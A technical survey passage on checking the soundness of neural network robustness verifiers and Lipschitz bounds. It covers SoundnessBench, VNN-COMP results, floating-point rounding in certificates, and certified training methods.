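A bug in the program that computes a bound can make the bound invalid even if the underlying theorem is correct. Such bugs are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to the most difficult verification problems. At the 2023 verification competition, the team behind the verifier Marabou reported proofs for all the properties in a set of tests on vision transformers. No tool had a counterexample to any of them. The result tables in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) show long runs of these properties where one tool reported a proof after about a minute and the others returned nothing. Marabou's 100% result turned out to be unsound, which Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, attribute to problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

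Zhou and colleagues then built a test set of properties that they knew to be false. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs and to classify everything around those inputs correctly. Three choices made these counterexamples hard to find:

- Each one lies close to a corner of its box, with every coordinate at least 98% of the way to the edge.
- Training aimed for a very small error, with the wrong class ahead by only about 0.01.
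- Training also used attacks to find other errors and remove them, and it kept the 300 most recent attack inputs for each example so that old errors did not return.

The researchers planted 260 counterexamples and kept the 206 that strong attacks failed to find, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. They mixed in ordinary properties so that developers could not assume every property was false. A verifier that reports a proof for a property with a planted counterexample must contain a bug.

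Three of the four verifiers tested did so:

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | two with average pooling | error in auto_LiRPA |
| NeuralSAT | the same two | the same error |
| Marabou, 2023 version | one with tanh neurons, two vision transformers | unknown |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou returned no false results, although neither could handle the transformers. No verifier returned a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks or the convolutional networks without pooling, so the bugs were in less common operations.

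Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its average. The library auto_LiRPA handled every window as if it moved by its own width, without overlap, and gave no warning when windows did overlap. This can make a Lipschitz bound too small. For example, suppose a network averages neighbouring pairs of four inputs a, b, c and d, then adds the averages. With overlapping windows, the sum is (a + 2b + 2c + d)/2, and its Lipschitz constant in the largest-coordinate norm is 3. A program that treats the windows as separate analyses (a + b + c + d)/2 instead and returns 2.

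After Zhou and colleagues reported the error, the developers of auto_LiRPA fixed it, and the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both adopted the fix. Before that, comparing the two verifiers could have given false reassurance, since both relied on the faulty library. Agreement between two programs is independent evidence only if they do not share the code that computes the bounds.

### What competition results reveal

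*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 scoring rules, which the 2026 competition kept. A correct answer scores 10 points and an incorrect one scores −150. A guess that is right with probability p therefore scores 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p exceeds 150/160, or 93.75%.

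Two tools ended up on either side of this limit in a test of sentence classifiers:

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Accuracy | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 841 | 54 | 94.0% | 310 |
| NeuralSAT | 963 | 86 | 91.8% | −3,270 |

The penalty is limited because a negative total on a benchmark counts as zero in the overall ranking. Once a tool's total is below zero, further errors on that benchmark don't lower its position.

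Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 incorrect results in the main track. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an early prototype with a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The other 180 came from seven tools: 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT, 2 from SobolBox and 1 each from CORA and α,β-CROWN. The published totals combine false proofs with missing counterexamples, which also count as incorrect, so the competition detected at most 180 false proofs from these seven tools. Five tools had no incorrect results, including vibecheck, which its developers created with an AI coding agent in two months.

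The number of undetected false proofs is unknown. When tools disagree, the organizers require the tool that reports a violation to supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof earns full points if no tool finds one. SobolBox, for example, samples the output range and reports that a property holds if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer describes this method as unsound, but SobolBox received credit for 204 such verdicts. On a benchmark of image generators, it had nine accepted "proofs", more than any other tool, and two incorrect results.

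The 2026 competition reused the vision transformer benchmark from 2023. ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the next best tool reported 123, and again no tool found a counterexample. The benchmark's creators had removed most of the images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining ones may not reveal unsoundness. ACT's result resembles Marabou's in 2023, but nothing shows that it is wrong. The planted transformers in SoundnessBench would test ACT directly, but the competition's version of that benchmark contains no transformers, and ACT did not enter it.

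The organizers also include tests with answers known in advance. One set encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as ReLU networks. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple had 14 incorrect results and CORA had one.

### A sequence of tests

Small functions with known constants can serve the same purpose for Lipschitz bounds. A program has a fault if it returns less than the exact constant for any of the following, in the largest-coordinate norm:

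| Function | Exact constant | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | a solver result that violates its constraints |
| ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | false coupling between neurons |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.01 − x) | 2 | sparse sampling, a gap between cases after a split |
| Running network, radius 1 | 4 | the wrong norm, a bound from a smaller region |
| Sum of averages of neighbouring pairs, four inputs | 3 | mishandled overlapping windows |

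Someone who has to judge a bound can work through four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. Compare the bound with sampled slopes. Compute gradients at random points and at the corners of the region, and search for pairs of points with a large ratio of output change to input change. One value above the bound refutes it, apart from rounding. With a claimed bound of 2 for the running network at radius 1, forty random gradients expose the error with probability 99%.

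2. Run the program on tiny networks with known constants. Besides the functions in the table, use small random networks that an exact method such as ExLipBaB can solve. They should contain every type of layer in the real network, with the same settings, since the pooling error appeared only when windows overlapped.

3. Plant a steep spot that sampling is unlikely to find. For example, add K · (ReLU(x1 − a) − 2·ReLU(x1 − a − w) + ReLU(x1 − a − 2w)) to the output. This is a tent with slopes K and −K and a base of width 2w, which should lie inside the region. If the original network's constant is at most B, the new one's is at least K − B. With B = 4 and K = 100, a result below 96 proves that at least one of the two bounds is invalid. For verifiers, SoundnessBench provides ready-made cases. If a verifier fails, a tool called DelBugV can shrink the network to a smaller one that still triggers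 the bug.

4. Check the proof with a separate program. For LipSDP, the checker needs only the weights, the multipliers and ρ. For branch and bound, it has to confirm that the cases cover the region and that the bound for each case is valid. Some verifiers already produce proofs that another program can check, and Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. But as Zhou and colleagues note, this covers only the verifier that produces them. A checker also has to rely on a correct theorem. The multipliers that LipSDP-Network returned for the cosine network would pass any numerical check of its matrix inequality, because the error was in the lemma that connected the inequality to the Lipschitz constant.

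## Rounding error in the certifier and in the deployed network

Float32, the usual number format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. The computer rounds the result of every operation to fit this format. The proofs in the previous sections assume exact arithmetic, so rounding in either the program that computes the bound or the network when it runs can invalidate a certificate.

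### Rounding the bound in the safe direction

The product of the Euclidean norms for the running network is √2 · √2 · √2, or about 2.828. A computer that keeps three decimal digits and rounds to the nearest number stores √2 as 1.41 and gets 2.81, which is too small. *Outward rounding* prevents this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. The computer then stores √2 as 1.42, rounds both products up, and gets 2.87, which is sound but slightly looser than the exact product.

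*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) presents GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly. GPUPoly replaces each coefficient of its linear bounds with an interval and rounds the interval's ends outward. This doubles the memory, more than doubles the number of operations, and prevents the use of standard matrix libraries.

According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum and CORA ignore rounding error by assuming real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations. In 2024, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein found adversarial examples inside certified radii that rounding had inflated.

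### Exact fractions and a machine-checked proof

A program can also avoid rounding by storing every number as a fraction of two whole numbers of any length. Every finite floating-point weight is such a fraction, and adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing fractions gives another one. The square root of a fraction may not be a fraction, so the program has to replace it with one that is slightly too large.

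*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier built this way in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a mathematical specification. The certifier computes square roots with Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces an estimate r of √x with the average of r and x/r. If the first estimate is at or above √x, no later estimate falls below it. For √2, starting from 2, the next three estimates are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422.

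The proof covers the code that bounds the spectral norms, the code that combines these bounds into a constant for each pair of classes, and the final test. It shows that if the program certifies an output, every input within the radius gets the same class. The proof assumes three standard theorems: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and that the norm of MᵀM is the square of the norm of M. It applies to fully connected ReLU networks without biases and models the network in real arithmetic.

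Tobler and colleagues also found that rounding can make the unverified certifier published by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson in 2021 unsound. On a tiny network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, that program computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every output at every radius. The verified certifier returned a sound bound of about 7 · 10⁻¹². This is far above the true constant, presumably because the square-root routine stops once two successive estimates differ by at most 10⁻¹¹.

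On an MNIST classifier, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points less than the unverified one. Exact arithmetic made it slow, however, and computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Why a larger constant cannot absorb the network's rounding

Exact arithmetic in the certifier doesn't change how the network runs. Take the function

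ReLU(x + B) − B, with B = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216.

For x between 0 and 2, this function equals x, so its Lipschitz constant there is 1. But just above 2²⁴, float32 can represent only even whole numbers. At x = 1, the exact sum 16,777,217 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard tie-breaking rule rounds it to 16,777,216, so the output is 0. The next float32 input is about 10⁻⁷ larger, but its sum rounds to 16,777,218, so the output is 2.

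As Murray points out, a floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant in the usual sense. Rounding can make the outputs for two almost identical inputs differ by a fixed amount. Because a format has only finitely many inputs, the ratio of output change to input change does have a bound, but in this example it is at least 16.8 million, which would make any certificate at an ordinary radius vacuous. The certificate therefore needs a fixed allowance for rounding error in addition to L·r.

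The example also shows that the test must include this allowance twice. Around x = 1 with radius 0.5, the uncorrected test gives 0 + 1 · 0.5 = 0.5, so it wrongly certifies that the output stays below 1.5, when the output actually reaches 2. The output is 1 too low at the centre and almost 1 too high at the next input. Allowing for an error of 1 at each gives 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, which is a valid upper bound.

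### False certificates from the verified certifier

Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate how much the output can change, but this slack does not always cover rounding error. Murray tested this on the certifier and the three image classifiers of Tobler and colleagues. For each classifier, a search found 30 counterexamples, each a pair of inputs that lie within a certified radius of each other but that the float32 network classifies differently. Exact arithmetic confirmed every pair.

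The radii were tiny, from about 4 · 10⁻⁸ to 2 · 10⁻⁶. Less precise formats gave larger radii. In float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, they ranged from about 4 · 10⁻⁴ to 9 · 10⁻³, and in float64, which keeps 53, from about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 · 10⁻¹⁵.

Murray then searched for counterexamples around ordinary test images at the radii normally used for these classifiers, which are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. The search covered only images with standard 8-bit pixel values and found none. It could have missed some, but the result is plausible because rounding errors in these networks are very small and most images pass the test by a wide margin.

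A real-arithmetic certifier never checks whether the rounding errors are small. To demonstrate this, Murray altered the biases so that large numbers entered the last layer and then cancelled. In real arithmetic, the outputs stayed almost the same, and the Lipschitz bounds did not change at all because they do not depend on the biases. In float32, the rounding errors grew about a million times. The MNIST network's accuracy barely moved, from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the search now refuted certificates for ordinary test images at the usual radii:

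| Altered network | Refuted certificates | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, since the search is incomplete.

### Bounding the rounding error layer by layer

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz bound of the ideal network and separately bounds how far the computed outputs can stray from the ideal ones.

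Let u be the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in float32. A neuron with n inputs adds up n products of a weight w and an input z. Each product goes through one rounding when the computer forms it, and through at most n − 1 more as the computer adds it to the others. Each rounding multiplies it by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. The error in the sum is therefore at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ |wᵢ·zᵢ|,

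where the first factor is close to n·u. The order of the additions affects how many roundings a given product goes through, but never raises the number above n. The bound therefore holds for every order. Adding the bias causes one more rounding, which gives the factor κ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

The sum uses absolute values because the rounding errors may not cancel even when the products do. For a whole layer, Murray therefore uses the spectral norm of |W|, the matrix of the absolute values of the weights. In the running network, the spectral norm of |W1| is 2, while that of W1 is √2.

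Let S be a bound on the length of a layer's ideal output vector, and D a bound on the distance between the computed and ideal vectors. For a ReLU network, both follow from the previous layer:

Sₖ = ‖Wₖ‖ · Sₖ₋₁ + ‖bₖ‖

Dₖ = (‖Wₖ‖ + κ·‖|Wₖ|‖) · Dₖ₋₁ + κ·‖|Wₖ|‖ · Sₖ₋₁ + u·‖bₖ‖

The first term of D is the error from earlier layers, which the weights can amplify. The other two are new rounding errors, which grow with the size of the numbers the layer handles. Computing a ReLU adds no rounding error. Murray also includes a very small term for results so close to zero that the format stores them with fewer significant digits.

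The recurrence starts with D₀ = 0, because the network receives its input exactly. S₀ is the length of c for a bound at the centre c, and that length plus r for a bound over the whole ball of radius r. The rounding rule fails if a number exceeds the largest value the format can hold, so the certifier must first rule this out for each layer.

For the running network, take the ball of radius 0.71 around (1, 0.5), which encloses the box. In float32, the recurrence gives:

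| Bound | At the centre | Over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input, S₀ | 1.12 | 1.83 |
| Error after layer 1, D₁ | 4.0 · 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Error after layer 2, D₂ | 1.3 · 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 · 10⁻⁶ |
| Error in the output | 3.4 · 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 · 10⁻⁶ |

These are worst cases. At (1, 0.5) itself, float32 can hold every intermediate result, so the actual error is zero.

### The corrected test

Let E_centre and E_ball be the bounds on the error of the computed margin at the centre and anywhere in the ball. For any input x in the ball, the argument has three steps:

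1. The ideal margin at c is at least the computed one minus E_centre.
2. The ideal margin at x is lower than the one at c by at most L·r.
3. The computed margin at x is at least the ideal one minus E_ball.

The prediction therefore cannot change if, for every competing class,

computed margin at c − L·r − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0.

The Lipschitz constant applies only to the ideal network, so the argument has to convert the computed margin to the ideal margin at c, then convert the ideal margin back to the computed one at x. Each conversion introduces an error term.

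For the claim that the running network's output stays below 5, the margin is 3.5 and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant over the ball is 2. The test gives 3.5 − 1.41 − 0.000008, or about 2.09, so the certificate holds. In float16, the two error terms would total about 0.07. L can be any global or local bound that is sound over the ball, so the local Euclidean bounds from the earlier sections also work. The theorem covers Euclidean balls, and Murray leaves a version for the largest-coordinate norm to future work.

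Murray's certifier rejected every counterexample the searches had found, and it certified nothing for the altered networks at the usual radii. Murray also proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier's roughly 2,000 lines of Python have no such proof. The Dafny proof does cover a certifier's code, but it leaves out the network's rounding.

### Gram iteration with tracked errors

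The test needs upper bounds on the spectral norms of W and |W|. Gram iteration approaches a norm from above, but rounding can push the result below it. Tobler and colleagues truncated the numbers to 16 decimal places after each step, to keep the fractions short, and added a bound on the resulting error before taking the square root.

The one-entry matrix (2) shows why this is necessary. Its Gram matrix is (4). Suppose the program divides by 4.1 to keep the entries small, which gives 0.9756, and then truncates to two decimals, which gives 0.97. Multiplying by 4.1 and taking the square root gives √(4.1 · 0.97) ≈ 1.994, which is below the true norm of 2. The truncation removed less than 0.0057, and adding 0.0057 to 0.97 gives √(4.1 · 0.9757) ≈ 2.0001, which is a sound bound.

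Murray made the method faster by computing the matrix products in float64 and keeping exact fractions only for the bookkeeping. The rounding error of each product is bounded in the same way as that of a neuron's sum, and the program adds this bound to the error from cutting. On the CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the computation time from many hours to 19.5 seconds. On all three image classifiers, the new norm bounds agreed with the exact-fraction bounds to about ten digits.

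### How many certificates the correction costs

The error terms can be much larger than the actual errors because they assume the worst case at every layer. Before deployment, a user can tighten them by also running the network in float64. At the centre, the measured distance between the float32 and float64 activations, plus the small error bound of the float64 run, bounds the actual deviation. The float64 run also gives the norms of the activation vectors there. Adding the most that these norms can grow within the ball gives a smaller S for each layer, and the result is still sound.

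The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray certified. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

| Network | Real arithmetic | Float32, worst case | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
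| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses 27 percentage points, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, loses about one. The difference comes from the inputs and the radius. New rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The average starting length S₀ over the ball is 29.2 for CIFAR-10 and 10.6 for EMNIST. The CIFAR-10 radius is also less than half the EMNIST radius, which makes L·r smaller relative to the error terms. On average, the error terms are 1.09 times L·r for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times L·r for EMNIST.

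Width also matters. When Murray widened the hidden layers of the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the worst-case loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Using measurements instead kept the loss to at most 1.4 points. The number format matters most, since the correction removed no certificates in float64 but all of them in float16.

### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, a collection of verifiers that includes GPUPoly, was the only other public tool Murray knew of that accounts for the network's rounding and handles networks of this size. In its own float32 setting, GPUPoly verified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Murray therefore also compared against a more lenient version that runs the analysis in float64 and accounts for only part of the float32 rounding. The table gives the percentage of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. Murray's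 float32 results include measurements.

| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, float32 (generous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

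In real arithmetic, GPUPoly's linear bounds are tighter than the global Lipschitz bound on CIFAR-10, but rounding more than cancels this advantage. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product in its backward substitution, and these allowances compound through the layers, whereas Murray's test subtracts a single total allowance from the margin.

The comparison is uneven in two ways. GPUPoly certified boxes that fit inside Murray's balls, which is a weaker guarantee, but all of the networks were trained to have small global Lipschitz bounds, which favours Murray's method. For ordinarily trained networks, the real-arithmetic Lipschitz bound may already be too loose for the test to certify anything.

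Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, and GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. Murray's times exclude the norm computation, which takes 5 to 91 seconds for each image network but only has to run once.

### When the order of operations changes

The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the terms. In float32, adding 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ from left to right gives 2²⁴ + 2. Starting with 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴, because each added 1 is lost to rounding. *TAO* (2025), which presents a method for checking outsourced neural network computations, lists summation order, the merging of operations, and scheduling among the reasons deployed systems give varying results.

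Szász and colleagues used sums like this to prove that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network but not for the deployed one. If interval arithmetic with outward rounding adds the two ones first, every step is exact and the result is the single value 2²⁴ + 2. That is correct in real arithmetic but excludes the 2²⁴ that a deployed network may compute. Interval arithmetic is sound for the deployed network if it uses the same order and precision as the network, but this guarantee is lost when the order is unknown or varies. On a plain sum, CROWN and DeepPoly reduce to interval arithmetic, so the example applies to them too. A longer sum is a counterexample for zonotope methods that widen their intervals to allow for rounding.

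GPUPoly is meant to cover every order of addition by moving each term of a sum outward to the next floating-point number. A sum of nine ones and 2²⁴ casts doubt on this. If the analysis adds the ones first, its lower bound in float32 is 2²⁴ + 6, but a network that starts with 2²⁴ gets only 2²⁴, which is below that bound.

Szász and colleagues also built manipulated networks that behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost everything in others. On a GPU, one was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them singly. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested detected the network whose behaviour depended on precision, or the least detectable of those whose behaviour depended on the order of floating-point operations. This order-dependent network behaved normally in all eight environments they tried, although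 some orders would make it misclassify.

Murray's bound covers the sum of nine ones and 2²⁴. With ten terms, it allows for an error of about 10 · 2⁻²⁴ · 2²⁴ = 10, and the computed result, 2²⁴, is 9 less than the exact sum. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the summation order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. The corrected test does not need that order, because an overestimate of the rounding error is enough for a sound certificate.

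The measured version of the test also remains valid when the order changes, provided that the margin and the measurements at the centre come from the same run. Those measurements are used only to bound the ideal margin, and E_ball, which covers the later runs, still allows for any order.

This answer to the objection about order depends on several assumptions:

- The hardware rounds every operation separately and to the nearest number. Murray's theory does not cover merged operations, specialised hardware routines or accelerators with reduced precision.
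- Each weighted sum really consists of n products that the computer adds in some order. Some fast convolution algorithms use other intermediate steps, so the bound does not apply to them directly.
- The network runs in the assumed format or a more precise one. A float32 certificate carries over to a float64 run with the same weights, because the error over the ball is then smaller. It does not carry over to float16.
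- The runtime keeps very small results instead of replacing them with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces them in float32, and derived larger error terms for this case, but has not yet checked that derivation in Rocq.

The Rocq proof is also for a single order of addition. The bound holds for every order by a standard textbook result, which the short argument about counting roundings reproduces.

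Nobody has reported running Murray's certifier on the networks of Szász and colleagues. Those networks rely on large numbers that cancel, so the error terms should be large and the certifier should issue no certificates, just as it issued none for the networks with altered biases.

### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its number format and order of operations. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on C code for neural networks and their components. Such tools could catch rounding effects that a proof based on the signs of slopes would miss. For example, the function x / (1 + |x|) never falls as x rises, but in float32 its value drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x increases from 15 to 15.000003.

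The tools are not yet a practical alternative. On 912 problems with known answers, they gave the correct verdict 11% of the time on average and an incorrect one 3% of the time. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, fewer than the 216,000 in the smallest of Murray's image classifiers.

The benchmark includes 108 claims about networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by construction. Manino and colleagues used this bound to establish that 54 of the claims are true, without allowing for rounding. In 18 of these, the claimed limit on the output equals the value at the centre plus the radius, so a rounding error could in principle make the claim false for the C code, but only if the slope were very close to 1 along the whole path from the centre to a corner of the region. The limits in the other 36 exceed that sum by more than 0.05, which is far more than rounding is likely to change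 the output of networks this small.

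## Deciding whether a bound is tight enough to use

A sound bound that is ten times the true constant certifies only a tenth of the radius that the exact constant would. On networks trained only for accuracy, such a bound often certifies no inputs at the radius being tested. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, reports results for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.5% accuracy. Within a Euclidean distance of 36/255, an attack failed on 32.5% of the test images, but none of them was certified.

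A tighter bound can make a real difference. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, compared a global and a local bound for one MNIST image and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons. The local bound came from a semidefinite program like LipSDP that also uses the pre-activation ranges. Both bounds are Euclidean, so the certified change per pixel is

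11.1427 / (28 · L),

where 11.1427 is the margin divided by √2 and 28 is the square root of the number of pixels. The global constant of 14.3764 gives a radius of 0.0277, or about 7 of 255 grey levels.

The local bound depends on the region it is computed over, and that region must be at least as large as the radius the bound certifies. Hashemi and colleagues therefore used bisection to find where the region's radius equals the certified radius. They found 0.0589, or 15 grey levels, with a local bound of 6.7529. They had trained the network to withstand changes of 0.05 per pixel, and only the local bound certifies this image at 0.05. One image on a robustly trained network does not show how much local bounds help elsewhere.

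### Comparing the bound with what the claim requires

The certificate condition L · r < margin can be rearranged to

L < margin / r.

The right-hand side is the *required L*, and only a bound below it proves the claim. For the MNIST image at radius 0.05, it is 11.1427 / (28 · 0.05) = 7.96, which lies between the local and the global bound. The required L is easy to compute, so it makes sense to start there:

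1. Compute the required L for each competing class, in the norms of the bound. Subtract the rounding allowance from the margin first, because Murray showed that the slack in a Lipschitz bound does not reliably cover rounding.
2. Compute an inexpensive sound bound, such as the smaller of the two norm products. If it is below the required L, stop. A tighter bound would not add anything to this claim.
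3. Otherwise, look for steep slopes in the region by sampling gradients or by gradient ascent. No sound bound can be below the steepest slope found. If that slope is at least the required L, no Lipschitz bound over this region can prove the claim, so bound the output directly or search for a counterexample.
4. If the required L lies between the steepest slope and the sound bound, tighten the bound and compare again after each improvement.

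A reasonable order for step 4 is to rescale the neurons first, then try local bounds with linear pre-activation ranges, then linear slope bounds, and finally splitting. The bound may still stay above the required L, because the true constant may exceed L even if the search found no slope that steep.

The running network, with centre (1, 0.5) and output 1.5 there, gives an example of each outcome:

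| Claim | Radius | Required L | Steepest slope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 0.5 | 9 | not needed | the product of row sums, 8, is enough |
| Below 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | tightening succeeds |
| Below 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | no Lipschitz bound can work |
| Below 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | no Lipschitz bound can work |

The global bound of 4 is too large to prove the claim "below 3". Linear pre-activation ranges with interval slopes give exactly 3, which is still not below 3. Linear slope bounds give 2, which proves the claim. The third claim is false and the fourth is true, but a Lipschitz test can't distinguish them.

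Huang and colleagues used a similar order to evaluate one of their CIFAR-10 classifiers. The global bound certified 51.0% of the test images. Another 35.2% were misclassified or successfully attacked, so no certificate is possible for them. Only the remaining 13.8% needed the local bound. This saved a lot of computation, since a local bound requires new matrix norms for every image, and power iteration took 137 steps on average for one of the layers.

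### When the exact constant is too loose

In the last row of the table, the exact local constant, 4, gives an upper bound of 1.5 + 4 · 1 = 5.5 on the output. The output reaches only 4.0, at the corner (2, 1.5), because it rises from the centre with slope 2 for the first three quarters of the distance and with slope 4 only for the last quarter.

Bounding the output directly solves the problem here. Linear bound propagation with DeepPoly's choice of slopes gives an upper bound of 4.62, which proves that the output stays below 5. Interval arithmetic gives 6.5, which is looser than the bound from the Lipschitz test, so a direct bound is not always tighter.

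Another solution is to divide the region and apply the Lipschitz test to each part. Four boxes of radius 0.5 cover the box of radius 1, and the outputs at their centres are 2.5, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Even with the global constant of 4, the output can rise by at most 2 within each box, so it never exceeds 4.5 anywhere in the region. This takes four evaluations of the network, but the method is practical only for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

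It also helps to compare inputs only with the centre, as Avant and Morgansen do. Within the box, the output at any input differs from its value at the centre by at most 2.5 times the input's distance from the centre, so the upper bound on the output is 1.5 + 2.5 · 1, which is exactly 4.0.

Brau and colleagues describe when a Lipschitz certificate is exact. Suppose a two-class network outputs a single score that is zero on the decision boundary and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The certified radius is then the absolute value of the score. It equals the true distance to the boundary only if the score changes at rate 1 all the way there. If the score changes more slowly anywhere along the way, the certified radius is smaller than the true distance. Researchers have designed *signed distance classifiers* to have a gradient of length 1, so that the certified radius equals the size of the smallest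 change that alters the decision.

### Training the network to suit its bound

Sometimes a certificate fails because the network itself is not robust at the required radius. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of a standard classifier, a ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of about 146. Certifying a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, would require a valid L below 72, but none exists because the decision boundary is only about half that far away. No analysis of the trained network can certify this radius, so the weights have to change.

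Globally robust training, or GloRo, builds the certificate into the training objective. It adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · r, where L is the norm-product bound. If the extra class has the highest score, the prediction is not certified. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 2, and r is 0.1. With L = 10, the extra class scores 3.41, so the prediction is certified. With L = 30, it scores 6.24, so the prediction is not certified. Training counts this as an error and adjusts the weights to widen the margin and lower the bound.

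A bound that is very loose on ordinary networks can work well on a network trained to keep that bound small. The true constant is then small too, because it cannot exceed the bound.

Huang and colleagues trained with a local bound instead. For each image, they used the local product of norms, which leaves out neurons whose output is constant within the radius. They also capped each ReLU at a learned maximum, which makes its output constant above the cap too. This let them delete more than 45% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices. The table compares networks with six convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, at radius 36/255. Box constraint propagation (BCP) is an earlier method that combines a global Lipschitz bound with intervals.

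| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| GloRo | 70.7 | 63.8 | 49.3 |
| BCP | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 |
| Local bound | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |
| Local bound, MaxMin neurons | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |

Applying the local bound to the finished BCP network raised its certified share only from 51.3% to 51.8%, whereas training with the local bound gave 54.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the network adapting to the bound during training. The certified figures are not strictly proofs, because Huang and colleagues estimated the matrix norms by power iteration. They ran it until the vector had almost stopped changing, so the error is probably small.

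A third approach fixes the constant in advance by using only layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs. An orthogonal matrix preserves every length, so its norm is 1. One way to guarantee orthogonality is to take any square matrix θ, subtract its transpose, and apply the matrix exponential. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has the form [[0, t], [−t, 0]], and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t. Training can change θ freely, and the layer remains a rotation.

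ReLUs work poorly in 1-Lipschitz networks because they discard part of the signal. Brau and colleagues note that ReLU networks with norm-constrained layers can't represent the absolute value function without shrinking the gradient. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use sorting activations such as MaxMin, though adding skip connections to a ReLU network also removes the limitation.

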